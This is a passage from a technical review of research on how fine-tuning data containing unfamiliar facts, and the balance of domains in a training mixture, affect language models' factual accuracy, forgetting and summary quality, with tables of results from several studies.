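Two findings support this account. Llama models fine-tuned on the popular subjects attended more to the names in test questions. The two fine-tuned models also did about equally well on the most popular fifth of test subjects, but the gap between them grew as the researchers included less popular ones. If a model simply did best on subjects as popular as those in its fine-tuning data, the gap would have been largest for popular subjects.

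On larger question sets, training on the most familiar half of the data beat training on the least familiar half by about 4 to 7 points, and it matched or beat training on all the data. A random half did only slightly worse than the most familiar half, so a fine-tuning set may not need careful filtering as long as it contains enough familiar facts.

This fits the results of Gekhman and colleagues better than it first appears. In their experiment, adding unknown facts to known ones did little harm at the best stopping point, but training on unknown facts alone gave 37.5% accuracy, six points below the natural mixture. The studies differ on whether the most familiar facts are the best to train on. One likely reason is that Ghosal and colleagues kept half of their data, which probably included many facts the model recalled only some of the time.

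### When a whole type of knowledge is new

The average share of unknown facts in a training set doesn't show whether every fact in one domain is unknown. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on texts about 2,000 of these people, leaving the other 1,000 unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the known people and tested it on the other half.

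When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as a person's major, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on real facts from Wikidata and on the other attributes, even though the questions about those attributes still concerned known people.

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown people in the questions about one attribute. When the remaining questions were about known people, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown people dominated. When they removed the known people, so that every question about that attribute was unfamiliar, accuracy was already much lower with only 5% of the original number of questions. Part of this loss may come from lack of practice, since the second version had far fewer questions about that attribute. But the result suggests that a small domain made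 up entirely of unfamiliar facts can do more damage than its size implies.

Dang and colleagues measured how much attention the model paid to the person's name just before it wrote the answer. This attention fell along with accuracy, as Ghosal and colleagues would predict. Dang's team then added a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers, which greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on the affected attribute and on Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the names fell even further with the penalty, so weaker attention to names can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

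The damage spread mainly to tasks with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about unknown people, then tested them on rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on versions that used similar words but had a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on versions that expressed the same meaning in different words. Domains that share a template, such as two sets of records with the same fields, may therefore affect each other even if their subjects are unrelated.

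### Testing capacity, guessing and interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared three explanations for the loss of known facts:

- Limited capacity: new facts displace old ones because the model has limited room. The damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they concern.
- Imitation of guessing: training on unknown answers teaches the model to answer without grounds. The damage should be similar for any set of unknown facts.
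- Interference: new facts alter the model's representations of similar subjects. The damage should depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

They first reproduced the basic effect in Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the fine-tuning set contained only known facts.

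To tell the explanations apart, the researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

Fine-tuning on a million invented places reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points when the places had city-like names, and by about 4 when they had random identifiers. Limited capacity doesn't easily explain the difference, because the model had to store a million facts either way. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented names or random identifiers made little difference. The loss was still 38 to 41 points for places with city-like names and 4 for places with random identifiers.

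They also replaced one or two tokens of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's representations of the new names and of real cities, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. These are the results for 10,000 new facts:

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
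|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss grew steadily with similarity, as expected from interference. Training on city-like names also moved the model's representations of real places about twice as far from their starting point as training on random identifiers did.

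### Interference in an associative memory

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual knowledge as one large matrix W. Each subject x has a vector k(x), its internal representation, and each answer y has a vector u(y). Storing a fact adds the product of its answer vector and its subject vector to W. The score of answer y for subject x is then

score(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

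A training step on a new subject x′ with answer a adds η(u(a) − ū)k(x′)ᵀ to W. Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. For a subject x that the model already knows, the score of any answer y changes by

η · u(y)ᵀ(u(a) − ū) · k(x′)ᵀk(x)

The last factor is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Suppose the model scores Italy 0.5 points above Greece as the location of Milan, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 1 point for Bergadena. If the overlap is 0.7, Greece also gains 0.7 points on Italy for Milan, and the model now places Milan in Greece. An overlap of 0.05 would add only 0.05 points, so the model would still place Milan in Italy.

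Real training involves thousands of new facts that push in different directions. Under some simplifying assumptions, the probability of forgetting an old fact falls as this ratio rises:

m / (η · √(S/d))

The margin m is the old answer's lead over its closest competitor, d is the number of dimensions of the vectors, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old subject. A fact from a thinly covered domain probably has a small margin, so it should be among the first facts a model forgets. Consistent with this, ordinary fine-tuning in the experiments lowered accuracy more on maybe-known facts (about 21 points) than on highly known facts (about 13 points).

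The formula correctly ranks the four kinds of name in the table, but it does less well when the number of facts also changes. An average similarity of 0.45 means an average squared overlap of at least 0.20, so S is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers, while it is at most 10,000 for ten thousand city-like names. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but the experiments found about 4 points of forgetting from them and 10 from the city-like names. The explanation could still hold if much of the measured similarity is unrelated to how the model retrieves facts, but that needs a separate test.

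### Where the explanations conflict

The invented places are strong evidence against the idea that any unknown fact teaches a model to guess about everything, but they don't rule out narrower guessing. Identifiers that begin with "Loc_" look nothing like real city names, so a model could learn to guess only for those strings and still answer questions about Milan as before. It couldn't rely on this difference if the invented places had city-like names.

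The findings of Kang and colleagues also still hold, because their experiments tested what a model writes about subjects it doesn't know, while Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts it did know. Interference can explain why a model starts to place Milan in Greece, but not why another model says "I don't know" about unfamiliar subjects after training on relabelled examples.

The interference and attention explanations conflict more sharply. Language models alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of the factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, accuracy on old facts fell to 78.2%, nearly the same as after training all the weights (78.0%). The damage can therefore occur without changes to the attention weights. The amount of attention on a name could still have changed,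 since it also depends on the output of the feed-forward layers.

Both mechanisms may operate, but at different stages of training. Ghosal and colleagues used early stopping as one of their standard settings, so their models may have learned a shortcut before memorising the obscure facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned nearly all the new facts, and it can't learn them without using the names.

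Dang and colleagues found that shared wording spreads the damage, but random identifiers did little harm in questions worded exactly like those about real cities. Shared wording may matter mostly when the new names also resemble familiar ones, as the names of Dang and colleagues' invented people did.

### Early stopping, filtering and relabelling

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, since models learn to reproduce facts they already know before they learn new ones. It is harder to apply when the fine-tuning set covers many tasks or domains, because each may have a different best stopping point. Stopping early also leaves most of the new facts unlearned.

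Developers can remove unknown facts from the fine-tuning set, but this can reduce accuracy on weakly known facts. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on weakly known ones from about 15% to 4–5%, while ordinary fine-tuning with unknown facts left it at about 14%. A thinly covered domain may consist largely of weakly known facts, so strict filtering could make a model worse in the domain where it is already weakest.

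Relabelling keeps the unfamiliar questions but changes their targets. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in the set that was half unknown. Their published percentages imply these results for every 100 test questions:

| Targets for unknown questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Best stopping point | 43 | 57 | 0 |
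| True answers | 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also several right ones. Longer training did little further damage. However, relabelling requires testing what the base model knows, which took 170 answers per question in this study.

Dang and colleagues found that the order of the examples also matters. They trained a model on unknown facts first and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on known facts was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and well above that of a model trained on the same examples in random order. The ordering also helped with attributes that the final examples didn't cover, so the benefit didn't come only from repeating the right kind of question.

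### Self-distillation and parameter freezing

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while limiting changes to its predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together with the loss

ordinary loss + λ · (difference from the saved copy's predictions)

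The second term, weighted by λ, uses a standard measure called KL divergence to compare the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. The table compares self-distillation with other methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. "Old facts" are highly known facts that were not in the fine-tuning set.

| Method | Accuracy on old facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
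| Penalty on changes to the weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |

Self-distillation preserved most of the old facts but lowered the score on the new ones by about one point. LoRA helped much less. The benefit of self-distillation came from the saved copy's most probable tokens, since comparing only the top 76 worked as well as comparing the whole vocabulary, while comparing 76 random tokens did not help.

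Training only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which suits a developer who wants to teach only a format. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to one type of attention matrix. Self-distillation still worked in these models, with a loss of 2 to 3 points compared with 11 to 12 for ordinary fine-tuning.

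Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. On facts that the base model recalled well, accuracy was about 82% before fine-tuning. It ended at 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so ordinary fine-tuning led to a drop of about six correct answers. The damage on realistic data was therefore small and uncertain, although ordinary fine-tuning did worse than both remedies.

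### Learning doubtful facts with less confidence

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, adjust the training loss within each response instead of changing whole examples. They split the responses in a chat dataset into individual facts and give each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. A sentence that relies on a riskier earlier one inherits its score. For each token in a risky fact, the method adds the penalty

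λ · risk · (−log(1 − p))

where p is the model's probability for that token. The second factor is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, so the penalty mainly discourages high confidence. It applies only if the token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after the adjustment. The model therefore still learns the sentence, but less firmly.

Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary fine-tuning and two other methods. SEAL adds a special token that lets the model reject a target during training, and NOVA filters out examples that are unfamiliar to the base model. These are the average scores on three tests of factual accuracy:

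| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

PRISM had the highest average for all three models and didn't lower their average scores on general tasks. The gain for Qwen3-4B is too small to mean much, since changing λ moved that model's score between 73.7 and 74.5 with no clear trend.

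The tests also supplied reference text, including five retrieved passages per question for PopQA and TriviaQA, so they measured how well models used their input more than what the models remembered. The risk score reflects how well supported a statement is, not whether the base model already knew it, so a true but obscure fact with good support would receive little or no penalty. Yet the other experiments suggest that such facts can teach a model to invent.

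## How the training mixture divides quality between domains

When developers fine-tune one model on several domains, they must decide how much of each to include. Using all the available text gives the largest domains most of the influence. Equal shares mean repeating the small domains and leaving out much of the large ones. Experiments on meeting summaries show that changing the mixture improves summaries in some domains and worsens them in others. It affects omissions much more than fabrications.

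### The mixed loss

Write L_d for the average loss per token in domain d, and w_d for that domain's share of the training tokens. Training on the mixture minimises

L = ∑ w_d · L_d

and each step changes the weights by

−η · ∑ w_d · ∇L_d

where η is the learning rate and ∇L_d is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on domain d rises fastest. A domain with 1% of the tokens enters every step with a weight of 0.01.

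Each domain's share of the training tokens matters most when two domains need different values for the same weights. Suppose a training step lowers the loss by 0.002 in a domain with 99% of the tokens and raises it by 0.1 in a domain with 1%. The loss averaged over all tokens still falls, by about 0.001. With equal shares, the same step would raise the average loss by 0.049.

Transfer has the opposite effect. Many weights serve both domains, so training on the large one can also lower the loss on the small one. Thousands of council meetings can teach a model that minutes record decisions and end after the last item, which is also true of minutes for academic meetings. Whether training alongside large domains helps or hurts a small one depends on which effect is stronger.

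*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) studied mixtures of web text and small datasets full of facts, and found that a model with limited capacity can learn nothing from a dataset that makes up a small share of the mixture. Minimising the mixed loss is like packing a knapsack, since limited capacity is best used on whatever reduces the loss most. Suppose a fact lowers the small domain's loss by 0.5 and takes as much capacity as a pattern that lowers the web loss by 0.01. If the small domain is 1% of the mixture, learning the fact lowers the mixed loss by 0.005 and learning the pattern lowers it by 0.0099, so the capacity is better used on the pattern. The fact becomes the better use once the small domain's share exceeds about 2%.

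The threshold depends on model size. Below it, the same work recommends training on a random subset of the facts, so that each occurs more often, or adding versions that state the facts more compactly. These mixtures resemble pretraining data, so the thresholds may not apply to fine-tuning.

A small domain also has little influence on when training stops. Developers usually keep the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, with the lowest average loss on a development set. The development set in Sood and colleagues' meeting data has 1,087 meetings, and only nine are academic. If every meeting counts equally and the loss on each academic meeting rises by 0.5, the average rises by 0.004, which a tiny improvement on council meetings would outweigh.

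Even domains of equal size can need different amounts of training. In *mSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ten question sets with 1,800 examples each. One 8-billion-parameter model did best on a set of algebra problems after 1.25 passes through the data and on a set of science questions after 2.75. The researchers then removed each set from training once the model began to overfit it. Average accuracy across six models was 63.7% with this method, compared with 61.9% when training stopped on all sets at once. Part of that gain may come from selection, because the researchers used the same validation questions to decide when to stop and to score the models.

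### Proportional and balanced sampling

Under proportional sampling, each domain's share of the mixture matches its share of the available text. Under balanced sampling, all domains get the same share. If a domain has n_d tokens of text and the whole mixture has B tokens, each text from that domain appears

w_d · B / n_d

times on average in one pass. Repetition is therefore the price of balancing, as with the academic meetings that appeared about 11 times each. For a domain with no text at all, developers would need another source, such as synthetic data.

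A common formula makes each domain's share of the mixture, w_d, proportional to its size, n_d, raised to a power α. Setting α = 1 gives proportional sampling, α = 0 gives balanced sampling, and values in between give intermediate mixtures. With α = 0.5, the academic meetings would make up 6.6% of the mixture and appear 3.7 times each. Sood and colleagues tested only α = 0 and α = 1.

### Quality in five kinds of meeting

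Sood and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with QLoRA on balanced and proportional mixtures of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 million tokens. The table gives scores for the largest mixtures on ROUGE-Lsum, a version of ROUGE-L for texts with several sentences. It also gives scores for the model before fine-tuning and for adapters that were each trained on all the data from one collection.

| Meetings | Training tokens available | Before fine-tuning | Proportional | Balanced | Separate adapter |
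|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product design | 0.66M | 0.435 | 0.393 | 0.495 | 0.382 |
| Academic | 0.58M | 0.325 | 0.281 | 0.445 | 0.210 |
| Project | 0.94M | 0.389 | 0.204 | 0.367 | 0.126 |
| European Parliament | 19.7M | 0.330 | 0.534 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| City council | 20.4M | 0.220 | 0.694 | 0.648 | 0.703 |
| Macro average | | 0.340 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.397 |
| Micro average | | 0.252 | 0.637 | 0.615 | 0.647 |

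Balancing helped all three small collections and hurt the council meetings, so it did better on the macro average but worse on the micro average, which council meetings dominate. Over three runs with different random seeds, it was better by an average of 0.17 to 0.23 on the small collections and worse by an average of 0.04 on council meetings. The two mixtures did about equally well on parliamentary debates. With only 2 million tokens, their macro averages were nearly identical (0.316 and 0.314).

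Proportional fine-tuning lowered ROUGE scores on all three small collections compared with the untouched model. Most of the training examples were council meetings, whose minutes average about 100 tokens, so the model may have learned a style that doesn't suit longer records. BERTScore fell only for project meetings, and very slightly. With balanced fine-tuning, project meetings still scored slightly below the untouched model on ROUGE but slightly above it on BERTScore, so balancing did not clearly solve the problem for them.

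Proportional sampling takes a lot of data to cover a small domain. The 32-million-token proportional mixture contained 436,000 tokens of academic meetings, only slightly more than the 397,000 in the 2-million-token balanced mixture. The academic scores were also similar, at 0.281 for the proportional mixture and 0.258 for the balanced one. Averaged over three seeds, the balanced mixture scored higher, at 0.256 against 0.203. The roughly 30 million extra tokens from other meetings did not reliably improve results on academic ones.

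Repeating the academic meetings improved the academic score. It rose from 0.258 to 0.419 as the balanced mixture grew from 2 to 8 million tokens, although the larger mixture used each academic meeting only 2.8 times per pass. Using each one 11 times per pass raised the score only to 0.445. The best checkpoint of the largest run came after three passes, when the model had trained on each academic meeting about 33 times.

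### Omissions changed more than invention

ROUGE can't show whether the proportional model left more out or made more up. The fact-by-fact scores can, within the limits of the judge described earlier. These are the results for the two 32-million-token mixtures:

| Meetings | Completeness, proportional | Completeness, balanced | Faithfulness, proportional | Faithfulness, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
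| Product design | 0.428 | 0.496 | 0.875 | 0.892 |
| Academic | 0.136 | 0.209 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Project | 0.125 | 0.201 | 0.786 | 0.791 |
| European Parliament | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.359 | 0.418 |
| City council | 0.580 | 0.550 | 0.701 | 0.691 |
| Macro average | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.728 | 0.742 |

In each of the three small collections, balancing raised completeness by about 7 points and faithfulness by less than 2. The 95% intervals for macro-averaged faithfulness overlap (0.70–0.75 for proportional and 0.73–0.76 for balanced), while those for completeness overlap only slightly (0.31–0.36 and 0.35–0.40). Thin fine-tuning coverage mainly made the model leave out facts that were in the reference minutes. The transcript supported the statements it wrote about equally well under either mixture.

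The academic meetings were the smallest collection, yet their summaries were the most faithful under both mixtures. This doesn't show that thin coverage makes a model more faithful, because the summaries captured only 14% to 21% of the reference facts and the test set had only six academic meetings.

The lowest faithfulness was in a large collection, the European Parliament debates. It was also lower in the mixtures with more parliamentary text:

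| Mixture | Parliamentary tokens | Faithfulness on parliamentary debates |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 2M | 0.4M | 0.502 |
| Proportional, 2M | 0.9M | 0.438 |
| Balanced, 32M | 6.4M | 0.418 |
| Proportional, 32M | 14.9M | 0.359 |

Sood and colleagues suspect that the truncated transcripts caused the model to make things up, because they trained it to report outcomes missing from its input. They did not test this by training on complete transcripts, but the pattern fits their explanation. If they are right, faulty training pairs in a well-covered domain caused far more fabrication than a shortage of pairs did in the small domains.

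### Balancing tokens or examples

Developers can also balance the number of examples. Sood and colleagues compared the 2-million-token balanced mixture with the similarly sized mixture described earlier, which has 43 meetings from each collection. The mixture with equal numbers of meetings had about 45% more tokens from academic meetings than the balanced mixture did, and less than half as many from council meetings.

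Scores moved in the same directions as the token counts. From equal examples to equal tokens, the academic score fell from 0.292 to 0.258 and the council score rose from 0.505 to 0.562. The academic difference is smaller than the variation between draws. The council difference is more convincing, though the equal-token council score averaged 0.553 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.033.

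Only summary tokens count towards the mixed loss, so a domain's share of all tokens or of examples does not exactly match its weight in that loss. In the largest proportional mixture, academic meetings supplied 1.4% of the tokens and 0.6% of the examples, but their weight depended on the length of the minutes that served as their summaries.

### The same mixtures in a smaller model

Sood and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, which has fewer than half as many weights. Averaged over three budgets, balancing again helped the three small collections and hurt the two large ones. But the cost was much higher than in the 7-billion-weight model. These are the ROUGE-Lsum scores at 32 million tokens:

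| Meetings | Proportional | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Product design | 0.156 | 0.476 |
| Academic | 0.124 | 0.402 |
| Project | 0.105 | 0.229 |
| European Parliament | 0.531 | 0.220 |
| City council | 0.679 | 0.587 |
| Micro average | 0.617 | 0.496 |

Balancing lowered the micro average by 12 points, compared with 2 for Mistral-7B. The score fell most on parliamentary debates. A shortage of debate text can't explain that drop, because the balanced mixture had 6.4 million tokens of debates and scored 0.220, while the 8-million-token proportional mixture had 3.7 million and scored 0.426.

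Repeating the small collections so heavily may have left less of the smaller model's limited capacity for the debates. This was a single run, though, and the model's scores on debates barely changed as the balanced mixtures grew, so something else may have gone wrong in training. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that balancing will reduce quality as little in a small model as it did in Mistral-7B.

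### One joint model or separate adapters

Separate adapters avoid competition between domains but lose any transfer between them. In the first table, they beat the balanced model on the two large collections but did much worse on the three small ones, where they also performed worse than the model before fine-tuning.

Their failures were easy to see, since they consisted of irrelevant content and omissions rather than plausible inventions. On 7 of 20 product design meetings and 2 of 6 academic ones, the adapter repeated a single sentence until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Two of the 38 project meeting summaries were empty. The academic adapter copied the section headings of the reference minutes but wrote almost the same text under each one. The balanced model had no empty outputs and never reached the token limit on product design or academic meetings.

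The small adapters had too little training. With 43 to 98 meetings each, they received only 15 to 35 weight updates in five passes, and their development loss was still falling at the end. Longer training might have fixed some of the failures, so the result doesn't rule out separate adapters for small domains.

Exposure to each domain doesn't fully explain the gap, however. The academic adapter trained on each academic meeting five times and scored 0.210. The balanced model with 8 million tokens had trained on each about 5.6 times at its best checkpoint and scored 0.419. For product design meetings, exposure was again about the same, and the joint model scored 0.449 compared with 0.382. The other meetings therefore seem to have helped, although the joint model also received many more updates in total. The skills that transferred may have been fairly basic, such as how to write minutes and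 when to stop.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Charting Empirical Laws for LLM Fine-Tuning in Scientific Multi-Discipline Learning*, reached a different result with five scientific disciplines. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with LoRA on about 3.3 million examples. Mathematics supplied 61% of them, biology 1.6% and geography 1.2%. These are the shares of correct answers with all the data:

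| Discipline | Training examples | Separate adapters | Joint adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,000,000 | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Chemistry | 713,218 | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Medicine | 490,766 | 58.1% | 54.9% |
| Biology | 51,427 | 71.3% | 70.2% |
| Geography | 39,749 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Average | | 68.3% | 67.7% |

The average difference is only 0.6 points, which random variation could easily explain. The joint adapter was ahead by about 2 points with 20% or 50% of the examples and behind with 10% or 70%. Its average also changed with its rank, from 67.7% at rank 16 to 64.3% at rank 80 and 69.8% at rank 160.

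Geography, the smallest discipline, had almost 40,000 examples, while the academic meeting collection had 43. The geography adapter received about 310 updates in one pass with batches of 128, and the three small meeting adapters received 15 to 35. A domain with a tiny share of a mixture can still have enough text to train an adapter, so the share alone doesn't show whether it needs joint training.

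The tests also differed. Outside mathematics, Wang and colleagues had the model choose between given options by comparing their probabilities. A model can't return an empty answer or repeat a sentence in such a test, so it would not have detected some of the failures in the meeting summaries.

A compromise is to train separate adapters, then train a small network to set how much of each to use for a given input. This method averaged 68.7% with all the data, and its biology and geography scores varied less with the amount of data than the joint adapter's did.

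Joint training also worked in a much narrower setting. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared one adapter trained on 16 documents with a separate adapter for each. The joint adapter did about as well, and training it 16 times as long made no measurable difference. This suggests that one adapter can hold several kinds of material when there is little of each, although these were individual documents rather than domains.

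### When repetition stops helping

Wang and colleagues also tested repetition by randomly duplicating biology and geography examples. The joint adapter's average rose from 67.7% to 69.7% with 100,000 examples in each domain, and fell to 66.7% with 300,000. At 100,000, each biology example was used about twice and each geography example about 2.5 times.

The gain at 100,000 was distributed unexpectedly across disciplines. Biology rose by 6 points and medicine by almost 4, although the researchers had not duplicated any medical examples. Geography, the smallest discipline, fell by 2.5 points. A second method, which duplicated only examples containing discipline-specific terms, did worse at both sizes, averaging 58.0% at 300,000. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety, since the model trained repeatedly on the same few prompts.

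In the meeting experiments, 11 copies per pass still did slightly better than 5.6 on academic meetings, so the two studies don't point to a common limit on repetition. A model may memorise short examples sooner. Academic minutes are several hundred tokens long, while biology examples average about 50 words and geography examples about 114.

Some of the joint adapter's weakness was unrelated to how the training data was divided between disciplines. Fine-tuning on science lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 80.8% to 72.5%. When Wang and colleagues added general instruction data, the science average rose to 71.2%, a larger gain than either repetition method achieved. Biology gained 8 points and geography gained 1. The separate adapters were trained without this extra data, so their 68.3% can't be fairly compared with the 71.2%.

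### Imbalance before fine-tuning

A base model's coverage may already be uneven when fine-tuning begins. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) studied this in mid-training, a stage of continued pretraining on selected material before fine-tuning. They used five domains of reasoning problems: ciphers, invented mathematical operations, formal logic, puzzles and counterfactual questions. Each domain has its own artificial rules, which limits how much knowledge of one helps with another.

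They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 30 mixtures of about 1.5 billion tokens, with five runs of each. A fixed set of other reasoning problems was part of every mixture, and the shares below refer to the rest. For all five domains, average accuracy was highest when the domain's share was between 10% and 40%. With 12 extra mixtures included, the averages for two of the domains were:

| Domain | Share below 10% | Share of 10–40% | Share above 40% |
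|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 43.8% | 51.3% | 42.2% |
| Operations | 51.9% | 75.8% | 50.4% |

The mixed loss explains why accuracy is low when a domain's share is small, but not why it drops when the share is large, because a higher weight should reduce the domain's own loss. Perhaps the model learns general skills from the other domains and lacks them when one domain dominates. The extra text in a dominant domain also came from the same 25 types of rule, so it may have added little variety.

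The shares in a mixture must add up to 100%, so raising one domain's share always lowers at least one other. The best shares that Xu and Zheng estimated for single domains range from 9.9% for ciphers to 35.1% for puzzles. Together they add up to slightly more than 100%, so they can't all be used in one mixture. In a smaller test with a 4-billion-parameter model, the middle band again did best, but one of the estimated best shares moved by 17.5 percentage points.

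Accuracy on operations and counterfactual questions fell when a mixture left out both domains, but it also fell in a control run that replaced all five domains with ordinary educational web text. With the mixture, which was 72% ciphers, accuracy on operations fell from 60.4% in the base model to 33.2%, and accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 83.6% to 45.6%. In the control run, accuracy fell less on operations, to 45.6%, but further on counterfactual questions, to 29.2%.

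Much of the damage may therefore come from continued training on other material, whatever its mixture of reasoning domains. The effect also varied by model. With the same 72% cipher mixture, the 4-billion-weight model still answered 90.5% of counterfactual questions correctly.

### Trying to correct the imbalance later

Xu and Zheng then tried to repair 24 of the models with fine-tuning data that favoured the neglected domains. If a domain had a mid-training share of M_d, its share of the fine-tuning data was proportional to

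max(0, 60% − M_d)

For the mixture dominated by ciphers, this meant no ciphers, 28% each for operations and counterfactual questions, 23% for logic and 21% for puzzles.

Accuracy rose in 116 of the 120 combinations of model and domain, by an average of 4.3 points across all 120. The researchers also compared every pair of domains within each model, 240 pairs in all, and found none in which the accuracy gap shrank by 5 points or more. Fine-tuning every model with the same mixture raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, and again none of the 240 gaps shrank by 5 points or more.

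This evidence is weaker than it appears. Under the formula, the gains in two domains could differ by at most about 7 points, so it was difficult to narrow a gap by 5. When the researchers concentrated the data more heavily on neglected domains in six of the models, 12 of 60 gaps narrowed by that much, but the average gain fell by about half. Gaps also reflect differences in difficulty between domains. The base model got 83.6% of counterfactual questions right and 3.6% of puzzles, and no mixture should be expected to make those scores equal.

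Comparing mixtures within one domain avoids this problem. The gap between the best and worst mixtures for operations was 44.7 points before the corrective fine-tuning and 42.5 points after it. The gaps for ciphers and logic narrowed by half a point or less.

In a separate comparison in the same study, however, Xu and Zheng fine-tuned the model trained mainly on ciphers with their standard set of examples. Its accuracy on operations rose from 33.2% to 94.0%, higher than the 86.0% of a model whose mid-training had been balanced. Its accuracy on logic was still lower than the balanced model's, at 53.2% compared with 66.0%. Xu and Zheng describe the standard and corrective fine-tuning as having the same token budget and number of passes, so it is unclear why the standard fine-tuning produced such large gains and the corrective fine-tuning such small ones. Without an explanation, the study can't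 establish whether fine-tuning can make up for thin coverage at an earlier stage.

These scores all measure correct answers to reasoning problems. They don't distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that invents an answer, so they add nothing to the evidence from the meeting summaries on whether thin coverage makes models invent more.

### Learned mixture weights

Developers can also use an algorithm to set each domain's share of the mixture. Xu and Zheng describe several methods designed for pretraining. DoReMi gives more weight to domains where the model's loss is furthest above that of a reference model. RegMix trains 512 small models on different mixtures and uses their results to predict the best mixture for a large one. A method that minimises the average loss over all text can still leave the model weak in a small domain, for the same reason that ordinary training does.

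Adjusting the training mixture during fine-tuning has produced small gains so far. In the experiments with ten equal question sets, Koh and colleagues tested DynamixSFT, which makes such adjustments, and it averaged 62.1%, compared with 61.9% for fixed shares.

Xu and Zheng used their fitted curves to choose a mixture of 10% ciphers, 12% operations, 16% logic, 30% counterfactual questions and 32% puzzles. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, average accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 66.1% for equal shares. The difference is borderline significant before correcting for multiple comparisons. Accuracy on logic was 15 points higher than with equal shares, but accuracy on ciphers was 9 points lower.

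## Whether more data from a thin domain makes output more reliable

New data from a thin domain should reduce errors caused by thin coverage because it can fill gaps, whereas rebalancing a mixture only changes how often a model trains on existing examples. New data has helped most when the input already contains the facts and the model only has to learn how to express them. When a model has to answer from memory, training it on more text from the domain has often failed to help and has sometimes lowered accuracy.

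### Models trained further on science

Several developers have trained general models further on scientific material. Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested whether this makes the models more reliable. In their benchmark, SciFactCheck, a model writes a 200-word paragraph about a scientific concept from memory, then lists references that support it. The 2,500 concepts come in equal numbers from engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social and behavioural sciences, and the arts and humanities. They tested 18 models, including seven science models, each paired with its general counterpart.

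Two of the scores depend on splitting each paragraph into claims. OpenFActScore checks the claims against a reference text on the concept, usually a survey paper, and VeriScore checks them against web search results. The researchers also used a classifier to rate how certain the wording sounded, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its own tokens. These are the median results:

| Measure | General models | Science models | Effect size |
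|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the reference text (OpenFActScore) | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Support on the web (VeriScore) | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
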